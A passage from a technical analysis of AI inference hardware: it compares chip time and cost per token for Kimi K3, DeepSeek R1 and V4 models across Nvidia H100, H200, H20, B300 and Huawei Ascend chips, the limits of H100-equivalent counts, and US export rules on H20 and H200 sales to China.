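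*Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari et al., 2026) reports a similar limit on one B300 server, which could hold 3.25 million tokens of cache. In a test on recorded coding sessions with a median input of 142,000 tokens, throughput stopped rising above eight concurrent sessions. The share of input read from the cache fell below 10%, although 95% was possible, and the chips were recomputing contexts they had just discarded. A provider that buys only the minimum hardware therefore has little memory left for the large batches that would make it efficient.

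### Why the cost per token depends on demand

A provider has to keep all 16 chips running whether it has one user or fifty. In the H200 report, a single request produced 16.8 tokens per second, so each token took 950 ms of chip time. With 54 requests at once, throughput rose to 146.9 tokens per second and chip time fell to 109 ms per token. Throughput was still rising when the test ended.

Both times are far above the minimum in the table. H200s have to unpack FP4 weights before computing with them. LMSYS also found that the speed of a single request is limited by the delay of launching hundreds of small operations and synchronising the chips, rather than by arithmetic. Adding chips barely helps. vLLM measured 111 tokens per second for one user on eight GB300s and 118 on sixteen.

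The same chips each produce far more tokens per second when they serve many users. SGLang reports up to 2,808 tokens per second per GB300 on requests with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. If that figure includes both input and output tokens, each chip produces about 312 output tokens per second while also handling prefill, compared with 14 per chip when eight chips serve a single user.

At $2 an hour per chip, the rent DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, 16 H200s would cost $768 a day. Running around the clock at 146.9 tokens per second, they would produce 12.7 million output tokens a day, at about $60 per million. Serving one request at a time would raise that to about $530 per million. In late July, providers on the marketplace OpenRouter charged $15 per million output tokens, according to Chen and colleagues. A company with little traffic is better off buying tokens from a provider that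 pools requests from many customers, unless it has other reasons to run the model itself.

Most providers are far from running batches large enough to keep the chips' arithmetic units busy. To do that, an H200 has to use each FP4 expert weight for about 110 tokens every time it reads the weight from memory. Each expert receives only one token in 56, so the batch would need about 6,200 requests. At 98,000 tokens of context per request, the caches alone would fill 138 H200s. SemiAnalysis notes that Moonshot recommends installations of 64 or more accelerators.

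Epoch AI's rule of thumb for fast decoding with small batches divides a model's total parameters by (number of experts)^0.44 ÷ (activated experts)^0.63. For K3 this gives about 800 billion, so K3 would need about as much hardware per token as a dense model with that many parameters, nearly eight times the number K3 activates. The rule takes GPT-4's 16 experts as its reference, so it is only a rough guide for a model with 896.

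### K3 and V4.1-Flash at low and high traffic

Suppose a small provider serves 5 million output tokens a day. It needs 16 H200s for K3 and four for V4.1-Flash, the group size in vLLM's recipe for that model. The chip time per output token is 276 ms with K3 and 69 ms with V4.1-Flash, and the chips are idle for nearly all of it.

A large provider that serves 10 billion output tokens a day, at 20 tokens per second for each user, has about 5,800 requests running at any time, each with a context of 98,000 tokens. The table adds up the steps at the H200's peak speed and leaves out prefill.

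| H200 time per output token | K3 | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on activated parameters | 0.16 ms | 0.016 ms |
| Attention and search arithmetic | 0.49 ms | 0.005 ms |
| Reading the growing cache | 0.56 ms | 0.006 ms |
| Reading and rewriting the fixed tables | 0.18 ms | – |
| Network traffic to and from experts, at 50 GB/s | 0.32 ms | 0.074 ms |
| Reading the weights | 0.06 ms | 0.011 ms |
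| Total | 1.77 ms | 0.11 ms |
| Chips for 10 billion tokens a day | 205 | 13 |

K3 needs four times as many chips as V4.1-Flash at low traffic and sixteen times as many at high traffic. Neither figure matches the ratio of their activated parameters, 6.5, because the size of the weights determines the chip count at low traffic, and the attention design determines it at high traffic with long contexts. With 5,000-token contexts, K3 would need about seven times as many chips at high traffic, close to the ratio of activated parameters.

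The figures in the K3 column are probably too low. The parts of the model that every token uses take up 113 GB, so an H200 that keeps its own copy has little room left for experts and caches. Several chips therefore have to split those parts, which adds traffic that the table leaves out.

Moonshot has since changed the most resource-intensive steps. According to vLLM, a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses sparse attention and stores its cache in FP8 or FP4.

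### Expert count, expert width and traffic

The shortened vectors in K3's expert layers come from LatentMoE, a design by Nvidia researchers. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the costs of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-235B, which has 128 experts per layer and activates eight for each token. A token's vector has 4,096 numbers, and each expert has an inner width of 1,536. In the paper's example, each of 64 GB200 chips holds two experts per layer.

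The first overhead is reading weights from memory. A GB200 does 10,000 trillion FP4 operations per second and reads 8 TB/s, so it needs 1,250 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Elango and colleagues calculate that an expert reaches this only with 1,418 tokens per pass. Each expert gets one token in 16, so the batch needs about 22,700 requests. But their formula counts every FP4 number as a full byte. Counting it as half a byte lowers the threshold to about 434 tokens per expert, or 6,900 requests, which is still a lot for a fast service.

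The second source of overhead is traffic between chips. Elango and colleagues find that sending the tokens to the experts and back takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. This estimate also seems high, because it includes only one of an expert's three weight matrices. Chen and colleagues count all three and get the same formula as DeepSeek's calculation for V4, in which the ratio of traffic time to arithmetic time depends on only one model setting, the inner width. Qwen3-235B has an inner width of 1,536. With 2.5 bytes per number, 10,000 trillion operations per second and links of 900 GB/s, its traffic takes (2.5 × 10,000 trillion) ÷ (6 × 1,536 × 900 billion) = 3 times as long as the arithmetic. K3's inner width of 3,072 would bring the ratio to 1.5 on the same chips.

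A designer can change four quantities, with different effects on the hardware:

- A shorter vector reduces weights, arithmetic and traffic in the same proportion, but if it is too short, the model loses information.
- Activating more experts per token improves quality but adds arithmetic and traffic.
- A larger inner width also improves quality. It adds weights and arithmetic but no traffic.
- More experts in total give the router more combinations to choose from. They add no arithmetic or traffic per token, but they all have to be in memory.

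LatentMoE shortens the vector and increases both expert counts by the same factor, which keeps the hardware requirements per token about the same. In training runs with models of up to 95 billion parameters, this gave higher accuracy for the same hardware requirements at inference.

Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, activated 8 of 384 experts per layer on full vectors of 7,168 numbers. K3 activates 16 on vectors half as long, so the traffic per layer is the same. But Moonshot more than doubled the number of experts per layer, to 896. If it had only doubled the number, to 768, K3 would have 389 billion fewer parameters and need about 207 GB less memory. The extra 128 experts per layer cost a busy provider almost nothing, but a small provider has to buy memory for them. On 16 chips, the minimum, each chip holds 56 experts per layer, as in the setup of *GC-MoE K3* (2026).

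### Shrinking the weights further

K3's experts are already in FP4, so a smaller installation needs stronger compression. Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, also set half of the expert weights to zero, keeping two pairs in each group of eight. Nvidia's newer chips can skip the zeros in hardware. The method chooses which pairs to keep and how to round them at the same time, and gives more importance to tokens for which the router weighted the expert heavily.

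The method was tested on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters and takes up about 595 GB in its released 4-bit form. The table shows average scores over six standard tests.

| Kimi K2.5 | Average score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.43 | 100% |
| Experts in FP4, no weights removed | 81.90 | 99.36% |
| FP4 and half the weights removed, best earlier method | 75.07 | 91.07% |
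| FP4 and half the weights removed, new method | 79.21 | 96.09% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 94.39 to 88.70. Smaller models lost more, with Qwen3.5-397B keeping 93.70% of its average score and Qwen3-30B keeping 89.30%. All six tests are question-answering tests, and small errors may do more harm when an agent takes hundreds of steps.

The method would shrink K3's experts from 1,446 GB to roughly 900 GB, including the scale factors and the record of which weights remain. The whole model, at about 1 TB, would then fit on eight H200s instead of twelve, with around 100 GB left for caches and working memory. Lee and colleagues did not test K3, and the H200 lacks the FP4 hardware that makes the format fast. On B200s, the method raised serving throughput by 18%, so a busy provider would gain much less than a small one that could do without a second server.

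## One model on Nvidia chips with different memory

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips do arithmetic equally fast. They differ only in memory, with the H200 holding 141 GB instead of 80 GB and reading it at 4.8 TB/s instead of 3.3 TB/s. H100-equivalents don't account for this difference, and running the same model on both chips shows how much it matters for generating text.

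SemiAnalysis does this with DeepSeek-R1 in InferenceX, an open benchmark that it reruns as chips and software change. Every request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The benchmark gradually raises the number of simultaneous requests, which makes the chips more productive but slows each user's text. The table combines results from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*. The B300 belongs to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation and has 288 GB of memory, which it reads at 8 TB/s.

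| Output speed for each user | Tokens per second per H100 | Per H200 | Per B300 | H200 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens/s | 116 | 1,388 | 2,207 | 12.0 |
| 50 tokens/s | 74 | 982 | 1,779 | 13.2 |
| 75 tokens/s | 50 | 647 | 1,457 | 13.1 |
| 100 tokens/s | 26 | 249 | 1,221 | 9.7 |
| 150 tokens/s | – | – | 862 | – |
| 200 tokens/s | – | – | 592 | – |
| Highest throughput at any speed | 1,376 | 2,965 | 15,868 | 2.2 |

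These figures count input and output tokens together, and only one token in nine is output. At 50 tokens per second per user, an H200 generates about 109 output tokens per second and an H100 about 8.

All the results by user speed use FP8 weights. The B300's highest throughput may not be comparable with the others, because SemiAnalysis also ran that chip in FP4 and does not say which format produced the peak.

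### What the H100's smaller memory does

R1's weights, like V3's, are 671 GB in FP8. Eight H200s hold 1,128 GB, which leaves 457 GB for caches. Eight H100s hold only 640 GB, so the model needs a second server, and data has to cross the much slower network between the two. If a provider separates prefill from decode, it needs two H100 servers for each phase, because both phases use the whole model.

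The H100 result at 100 tokens per second fits this arrangement. A user at that speed receives 1,000 output tokens in 10 seconds. If prefill adds one second, the chips process 9,000 tokens in 11 seconds, or about 820 per second. At 25.7 tokens per second per chip, that takes 32 H100s, which is four servers. So the benchmark probably ran a single user on two servers for prefill and two for decode.

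At 50 tokens per second, the same four servers would handle five or six users at a time, while one H200 server handles about 18. The H100's limited memory is a disadvantage in the same way that the size of K3's weights is for a small provider.

The H100's lower memory bandwidth explains much less. With six users, each step uses about 17% of the experts, so the 16 decode chips read about 134 GB, including the caches. Reading this takes 2.5 ms at peak bandwidth, but a step at 50 tokens per second lasts 20 ms. The H100s probably spend most of the remaining time exchanging data between servers, launching operations and waiting for each other.

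### How much of the gap is software

The H100 runs took place from 8 to 13 February 2026, while the H200 runs continued until 20 May. At up to 75 tokens per second per user, the best results came from SGLang on the H200 and from SGLang under Dynamo, Nvidia's software for coordinating many servers, on the H100. At 100 tokens per second, both chips used SGLang under Dynamo, and the H200 still produced 9.7 times as many tokens as the H100. The software versions may differ even at that speed, because SemiAnalysis rebuilds the software continuously and does not date the individual results.

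DeepSeek's published data from one day of traffic gives a better idea of what software and scale can do. Its H800s used 0.25 ms of chip time per uncached input token and 0.54 ms per output token. At those rates, one InferenceX request would take about 2.5 seconds of chip time, so each chip would process about 3,560 tokens per second.

InferenceX's H100s processed 116 tokens per second at 30 tokens per second per user, a thirtieth of that. The comparison is inexact because DeepSeek's users received only 20–22 tokens per second and its contexts were shorter, but the gap is far too large for these differences to explain fully. The benchmark's installations were also much smaller than DeepSeek's 144-chip decode units.

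At DeepSeek's scale, the H200's advantage over the H100 almost disappears. With the benchmark's longer contexts, reading caches and weights during decode would take about 0.26 of the 2.5 seconds of chip time per request. The H200's faster memory would save 0.08 seconds, about 3% of the total. Its larger memory might save a little more by allowing bigger batches.

Rental prices support the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis puts the hourly rate at large cloud providers at $1.17 for an H100 and $1.22 for an H200, a difference of about 4%. At those rates, a million tokens at 50 tokens per second per user costs $4.38 on H100s and $0.34 on H200s. If an H100 were thirteen times worse at inference in general, it would probably not rent for nearly as much as an H200. Customers presumably rent H100s for smaller models, for training, or in installations large enough to avoid the problem.

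The thirteenfold gap therefore applies when R1 runs on a few servers, but it isn't inherent to the chips. An outsider who converts H200s into equivalent H100s for R1 would need a rate between about 1 and 13 H100s per H200, depending on the installation's size and software quality.

The B300 and the H200 are easier to compare, because R1 fits into one server of either. At up to 75 tokens per second per user, the fastest runs on both chips used SGLang and FP8, and the B300 processed 1.6 to 2.3 times as many tokens as the H200. The B300's memory is 1.7 times as fast and twice as large. At 100 tokens per second, the ratio of tokens processed rises to 4.9, probably because the H200's best result at that speed came from a different software setup.

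Software matters most when each user wants very fast output. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, an eight-H200 server reads memory fast enough to give a single user of GLM-5, another large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, about 1,000 tokens per second in FP8. For 8,000 input tokens, the fastest FP8 result from a conventional serving program was 114 tokens per second, on B300s. TileRT, a program that compiles the whole model into one operation that never stops running, reached 340 on eight of the older B200s. To reach this speed, TileRT serves only one request at a time on each server.

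### A chip with little arithmetic and fast memory

The H20 is the opposite test of the H100-equivalent, because it is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but has more and faster memory. Nvidia designed it for China to stay under American limits on arithmetic speed. It does 148 trillion BF16 operations per second and 296 trillion in FP8, about 15% of the H100's speed. It has 96 GB of memory and reads it at 4.0 TB/s, according to Somala's *Ban the H20*, a 2025 guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

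A chip's balance point is its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth, in operations per byte. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025), a study of how models like R1 use hardware, calls it the ridge point. If a task needs more operations than this for each byte it reads, arithmetic speed limits the chip. If it needs fewer, memory bandwidth does.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
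| BF16 operations per second | 148 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 990 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.3 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s |
| Balance point, operations per byte | 37 | 303 | 206 | 281 |
| H100-equivalents by arithmetic | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| H100-equivalents by bandwidth | 1.21 | 1 | 1.45 | 2.4 |

Somala cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Nvidia produced over a million H20s in 2024. A million H20s match 148,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput and 1.2 million in memory bandwidth, an eightfold difference. Which figure is more accurate depends on the chips' workload.

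Arithmetic speed limits both chips in prefill. Each R1 input token needs 74 billion FP8 operations for the activated parameters and 25 billion BF16 operations for attention, which take 0.06 ms on an H100 and 0.42 ms on an H20. An 8,000-token prompt takes half a second of H100 time or 3.4 seconds of H20 time, so the H20's prefill throughput is 15% of the H100's for R1, and the ratio is about the same for any other model.

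The H20 can be better than the H100 for decode. The hypothetical model from the first section reads 1.39 GB for each output token at a context of 100,000 tokens. Reading this much takes 0.42 ms on an H100 and 0.35 ms on an H20. With grouped-query attention, the arithmetic takes 0.09 ms even on the H20, so memory bandwidth is the limit and the H20 generates 21% more tokens.

The same advantage is behind the widely repeated claim that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described the H20 this way in 2025. Somala's more precise figures for the H20 are 20% higher peak tokens per second and 25% less delay between tokens at low batch sizes. The claim is correct for decode when memory is the limit, but not for inference as a whole, which includes prefill.

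### Why the conversion rate depends on the model

R1 is an exception to the rule that decode depends on memory, because its latent attention needs about 17 million operations for each 70 KB cached token. That is 242 operations per byte, a little below the H100's balance point of 303 but more than six times the H20's. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* found the same change in measurements on an H100. GPT-3's attention does about one operation per byte at any batch size, while R1's comes close to the chip's balance point.

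The next table gives the minimum chip time per token on an H100 and an H20 for several models. Each figure is the longer of the reading time and the arithmetic time at peak speed, leaving out the network. In the decode rows for DeepSeek's models, the weights are spread over 144 chips, as they were at DeepSeek in February 2025, and the batches fit into an H100's memory.

| Work | H100 | H20 | H20's output relative to the H100's |
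|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model, decode at 100,000 tokens of context | 0.42 ms | 0.35 ms | 121% |
| R1, decode at 5,000 tokens, 88 requests per chip | 0.18 ms | 0.82 ms | 22% |
| R1, decode at 98,000 tokens, 8 requests per chip | 2.9 ms | 11.5 ms | 25% |
| V3.2, decode at 1 million tokens, 1 request per chip | 9.1 ms | 7.5 ms | 121% |
| V4-Pro, decode at 1 million tokens, 10 requests per chip | 1.1 ms | 1.2 ms | 89% |
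| R1, prefill | 0.06 ms | 0.42 ms | 15% |

Somala expected latent attention to make short and medium contexts depend more on arithmetic, while long contexts would still depend on memory. R1 fits this prediction on an H100 but not on an H20, where arithmetic is the bottleneck at both 5,000 and 98,000 tokens. V3.2 and V4-Pro do much less arithmetic per byte than R1 at long contexts, so the H20 recovers most or all of its advantage.

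The best chip for a model can also depend on batch size, because small batches read more weight bytes per token. R1 fits into the 768 GB of a server with eight H20s, but not into eight H100s. With 5,000-token contexts, the H20s spend longer reading memory than doing arithmetic until the batch reaches about 230 requests. Below that, each H20 can generate about a fifth more tokens than an H100 with the same batch. Above it, the H20 falls behind, while the H100 stays memory-bound until about 13,000 requests.

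A small provider with 50 users might therefore prefer H20s for R1, but DeepSeek, with thousands of users, would get much less from them. A count of H100-equivalents would not show either result.

Developers can also change the conversion rate by changing the model. SemiAnalysis observes that the leading open models, apart from Kimi K3, are now built on grouped-query attention, because latent attention adds arithmetic to prefill and AI agents send very long inputs. When a company replaces an older model with one of these, the value of its H20s relative to its H100s changes even if it buys no chips.

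The effect is smaller when moving from an H100 to an H200. For R1's attention alone, at very long contexts, memory bandwidth limits the H100, while arithmetic limits the H200 because its memory is faster. The H200 therefore processes R1's cache only about 1.24 times as fast as the H100, although its bandwidth is 1.45 times as high. For a model with grouped-query attention, the speedup is the full 1.45 times.

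### The rules on H20 and H200 sales

American export controls measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 16,000, the H20 about 2,400 and the B200 about 36,000. A limit on TPP alone treats the H100 and H200 the same, and it allows the H20, whose memory is faster than the H100's.

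IFP made this criticism in 2025, when Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. It proposed either adding memory bandwidth to the criteria or restricting data-centre chips that come with export-controlled memory. Soon after IFP published the proposal, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 exports violated its rules on supercomputers.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, the US Commerce Department considers licences for China case by case if a chip has an arithmetic performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions, as does AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900. The B200 meets neither. Exporters must report a chip's memory capacity, but the rule doesn't limit it, even though capacity determines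 whether a model like R1 fits into one server.

The rule also attaches conditions to each licence:

- The company may ship no more than half as many chips of a given product to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- American customers must not have to wait longer because of the exports.
- A laboratory in the United States has to test samples of every shipment.
- The buyer has to check who uses the chips remotely.

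The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so Nvidia cannot design a new one to fit just under the limits. The government takes 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that, as of mid-November 2026, Nvidia could legally ship the H20 and H200 to approved Chinese companies, but Washington barred the Blackwell and Rubin chips. Few H200s have arrived. Nvidia disclosed in August that the Chinese government had restricted H200 purchases. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment and that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

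On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The announcement came in the 11 days between the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his reinstatement, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang still argued for sales to China in written remarks to Congress on 1 December.

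The rules may soon tighten further. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to keep Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely in data centres abroad. This affects estimates based on tokens, because a developer can serve customers using chips that it doesn't own and that never enter China. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* lists several bills before Congress, including one to let Congress block individual licences and another to require advanced chips to report their location.

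### What the H200 cap would add

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the cap of half of American sales would allow about 890,000 H200s and similar chips into China, raising the country's total processing power by over 250% compared with the brief's projected 2026 baseline. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, based on records from a House committee, reports that the US government approved almost 880,000 chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which had asked for about 950,000.

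By arithmetic speed, 890,000 H200s are about 890,000 H100-equivalents. An increase of 250% or more therefore implies that IAPS's baseline is at most about 356,000 H100-equivalents. If the baseline were twice as large, the same chips would add 125%.

IAPS expects the H200s to give inference an even greater boost once memory is taken into account. This is true if the chips in the baseline have slow memory for their arithmetic speed, but H20s have fast memory for theirs. Each H20 adds eight times as much to a baseline measured in memory bandwidth as to one measured in arithmetic, so the more H20s the baseline contains, the smaller the H200s' contribution to inference looks.

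IAPS also estimates that DeepSeek could serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. At InferenceX's rate of 982 tokens per second per chip, 100,000 H200s running around the clock would process 8.5 trillion tokens a day. That is about 10,600 tokens a day for each user, or slightly more than one of the benchmark's 9,000-token requests. Many monthly users don't send a request every day, so the estimate is plausible for a chat service. It would not hold for AI agents, which can send 98,000 tokens at a single step, unless the chips read most of those tokens from a cache.

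## DeepSeek models on Huawei's Ascend chips

Few H200s have reached China, and DeepSeek now serves part of its traffic on chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Huawei's Ascend chips have different proportions from the H100 and much younger software. The per-token formulas still predict fairly well how the chips' speed changes with batch size, but the actual chip times are 1.6 to 2 times as long as calculated.

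### The 910C and the 950 series

The Ascend 910C has two dies in one package, and each die reads its 64 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s, according to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication between Huawei chips. Huawei scheduled two successors, the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT for the fourth, according to the market researcher TrendForce.

| | H100 | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
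| 8-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 1,500 trillion | 780 trillion | 1,034 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 128 GB | 112 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.3 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 1.4 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Balance point, BF16 operations per byte | 303 | 234 | 279 | 129 |
| H100-equivalents by arithmetic | 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| H100-equivalents by bandwidth | 1 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 1.21 |

Some of these figures are indirect. The 910C's speed is derived from a Huawei paper that divides measured throughput by peak arithmetic speed. The 950PR's speed is half of the 1,560 trillion FP4 operations per second reported by the Russian news site CNews. The 950DT's figures come from articles on two technology sites, TecnoAndroid (*Huawei Ascend 950DT*) and Megaobzor (*У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT*). The balance points assume that BF16 runs at half the 8-bit speed.

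The 910C has higher arithmetic throughput than the 950DT, but the 950DT reads memory 25% faster. The 950PR has too little memory bandwidth to decode well, but prefill needs very little bandwidth.

The name "950PR" also covers several chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei therefore sells several versions and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, whereas Nvidia sorts only the processors. The 950PR they tested had 128 GiB of memory, more than the 112 GB in the table. A count of 950PRs is therefore uncertain even before conversion into H100-equivalents.

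Shan and Patel also measured how long this chip takes to fetch a single item from memory. The delay was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 parallel tasks and 182 with 56. At 64 tasks it jumped to 391, probably because the chip has 56 vector cores and the other eight tasks had to wait. The formulas don't include this delay. It matters little when a chip reads weights in long runs, but it may slow the scattered reads of sparse attention.

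### DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384

CloudMatrix 384 is a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C chips in 48 servers. Its network links any two chips at about 400 GB/s, according to *ASAP* (2026), a paper on running prefill on this system.

In June 2025 Huawei and the Chinese AI cloud company SiliconFlow published a test of R1 on 256 Ascend 910C chips, 160 for decode and 96 for prefill. The 910C cannot compute in FP8, so they converted the model to INT8, which uses 8-bit whole numbers. On 16 benchmarks the converted model scored about as well as DeepSeek's own service. Their paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, compares the speeds it measured with those of Nvidia chips.

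| Tokens per second per chip | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| 910C, Huawei's test | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's profiling records | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service, 24-hour average | 4,026 | 1,850 |

All the tests used inputs or caches of about 4,000 tokens and gave each user about 20 tokens per second. In decode, the 910C handled 96 requests at a time and the Nvidia chips handled 128. The paper's headline prefill speed of 6,688 tokens per second is a projection that assumes perfectly even load across the experts. The decode figures for the 910C and for SGLang assume 70% of speculative guesses are correct.

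The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both phases. It was also faster than DeepSeek's live service, but this is weak evidence about the chip because the live service's average includes quiet hours.

Huawei and SiliconFlow emphasise throughput per unit of peak arithmetic speed. The 910C leads on this measure in decode, with 1.29 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second, against 1.10 for the H100. The measure favours chips with high memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed. The H100 leads in throughput per TB/s of memory bandwidth, with 658 tokens per second against 607 for the 910C.

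### Comparing the formulas with the measurements

In prefill, each R1 input token needs 74 billion INT8 operations for the activated parameters and, at this prompt length, about 10 billion BF16 operations for attention. Together these would take 0.063 ms on a 910C at peak speed. The measured time was 0.18 ms, so the chip reached about 36% of its peak. The same calculation gives 30% for SGLang's H100s.

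Based on arithmetic throughput alone, the 910C should reach 75% of the H100's prefill speed. It did better, most likely because of its network. At 10 MB of expert traffic per token, processing 5,655 tokens per second requires 57 GB/s of bandwidth, which is more than the 50 GB/s of an H800's network card but only a seventh of what CloudMatrix provides.

During decoding, each die stores one expert per layer plus the parts every token uses, about 17 GB in total. A chip's two dies therefore read 34 GB of weights in each pass, which takes 10.6 ms. With speculative decoding, each pass processes two positions and produces an average of 1.7 tokens per request. Each request adds 0.09 ms for reading its cache, 0.28 ms for arithmetic and 0.05 ms for network traffic. With 96 requests, a pass takes at least 10.6 + 96 × 0.42 = 51 ms and produces 163 tokens, or 0.31 ms per token.

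Huawei also ran smaller batches to give each user faster output, which makes it possible to test the formula at three points.

| Requests per chip | Time between tokens for each user | Measured tokens per second per chip | Measured chip time per token | Calculated chip time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 49.4 ms | 1,943 | 0.51 ms | 0.31 ms |
| 24 | 24.6 ms | 974 | 1.03 ms | 0.51 ms |
| 8 | 14.9 ms | 538 | 1.86 ms | 1.03 ms |

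Going from 96 requests to 8 multiplies the chip time per token by 3.3 according to the formula and by 3.6 in the measurements. The formula gets the trend right because nearly all the extra time goes into reading the same weights for fewer tokens. The gap between the formula and the measurements is wider than for DeepSeek's H800s, where the steps added up to 0.50 ms and the service took 0.54 ms.

Some of that gap comes from sending tokens to the experts and collecting the results. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports that this communication took at least 25% of the expert layers' running time, even on this network.

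### What other operators get

Huawei Cloud's commercial service reached 2,400 tokens per second per 910C in its best decode configuration, at about 50 ms between tokens. In production it aims for 35 ms, which requires smaller batches and lowers throughput. It also runs some of its prefill on the older 910B, so an estimate that assumes it uses only 910Cs would be wrong.

Memory can limit prefill too. *ASAP* had to cap inputs at 8,000 tokens per device when running V3.2, because each die has only 64 GB for weights and cache.

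DeepSeek models are harder to run on Ascend chips without Huawei's engineers. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 devices. Getting the two workloads to run took twelve patches to Huawei's version of the serving program vLLM. Yu also had to switch off several features that raise throughput because they caused crashes or wrong results. Hardware faults still stopped the service from time to time under sustained load. A well-staffed team can therefore get 90% of an H100's performance from a 910C, but a smaller company may need many more chips to serve the same traffic.

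### DeepSeek's software and its December figures

Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it warned that throughput would be limited until Huawei's 950PR systems shipped at scale in the second half of the year. On 30 September, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of the low-level programs it uses for matrix arithmetic, communication between experts, and attention. In October it published its serving program, DeepInfer, but gave benchmarks only for Nvidia chips, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*.

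On 1 December DeepSeek released its production inference code for Ascend. It said the 950 series was already handling substantial traffic for V4.1-Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It also published two hours of live data from the 950DT and an unnamed competing chip. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* gives the figures for both and reports that the industry believes the competing chip is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

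| V4.1-Flash, average input 98,000 tokens | 950DT | Competitor | 950DT ÷ competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 1.35 |
| Output speed for each user | 138 tokens/s | 239 tokens/s | 0.58 |
| Income per chip-hour at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan | 0.37 |

Tokens from both chips sell at the same price, so the income ratio approximates the throughput ratio if their traffic was similar. The 950DT has 23% of a B200's arithmetic speed and 50% of its memory bandwidth, so the 37% ratio is within the range expected from the accounting. Deutsche Bank's analysts estimate the 950DT's decode throughput at about 42% of the Nvidia chip's, according to World Journal's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*.

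The cache supplied 97.2% of the input tokens, which leaves about 2,700 new tokens per request. TecnoAndroid puts the 950DT's prefill speed at 26,030 tokens per second, so the new tokens would take about 0.1 seconds of chip time, compared with almost four seconds for the whole input. The income figure therefore depends heavily on DeepSeek's cache. It is also income before costs, and Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that DeepSeek did not disclose what it pays for chips, electricity or maintenance.

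TecnoAndroid also reports that decode speed rose from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second per 950DT, though it is unclear where the two figures come from. V4.1-Flash needs about 54 billion operations per output token when it checks five guesses at once, so the increase would raise the chip's use of its peak arithmetic from 13% to 36%. DeepSeek also spread the experts over 64 chips instead of 32, so better code was not the only cause.

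If these figures are right, serving the same number of tokens takes 2.75 times fewer chips than before. An outsider who divides DeepSeek's traffic by an outdated speed per chip would overestimate its Ascend fleet by that factor.

### Training on Ascend

Serving a finished model is easier than training one, because training also has to run the calculation backwards and update the weights, and a fault during training can interrupt the whole cluster.

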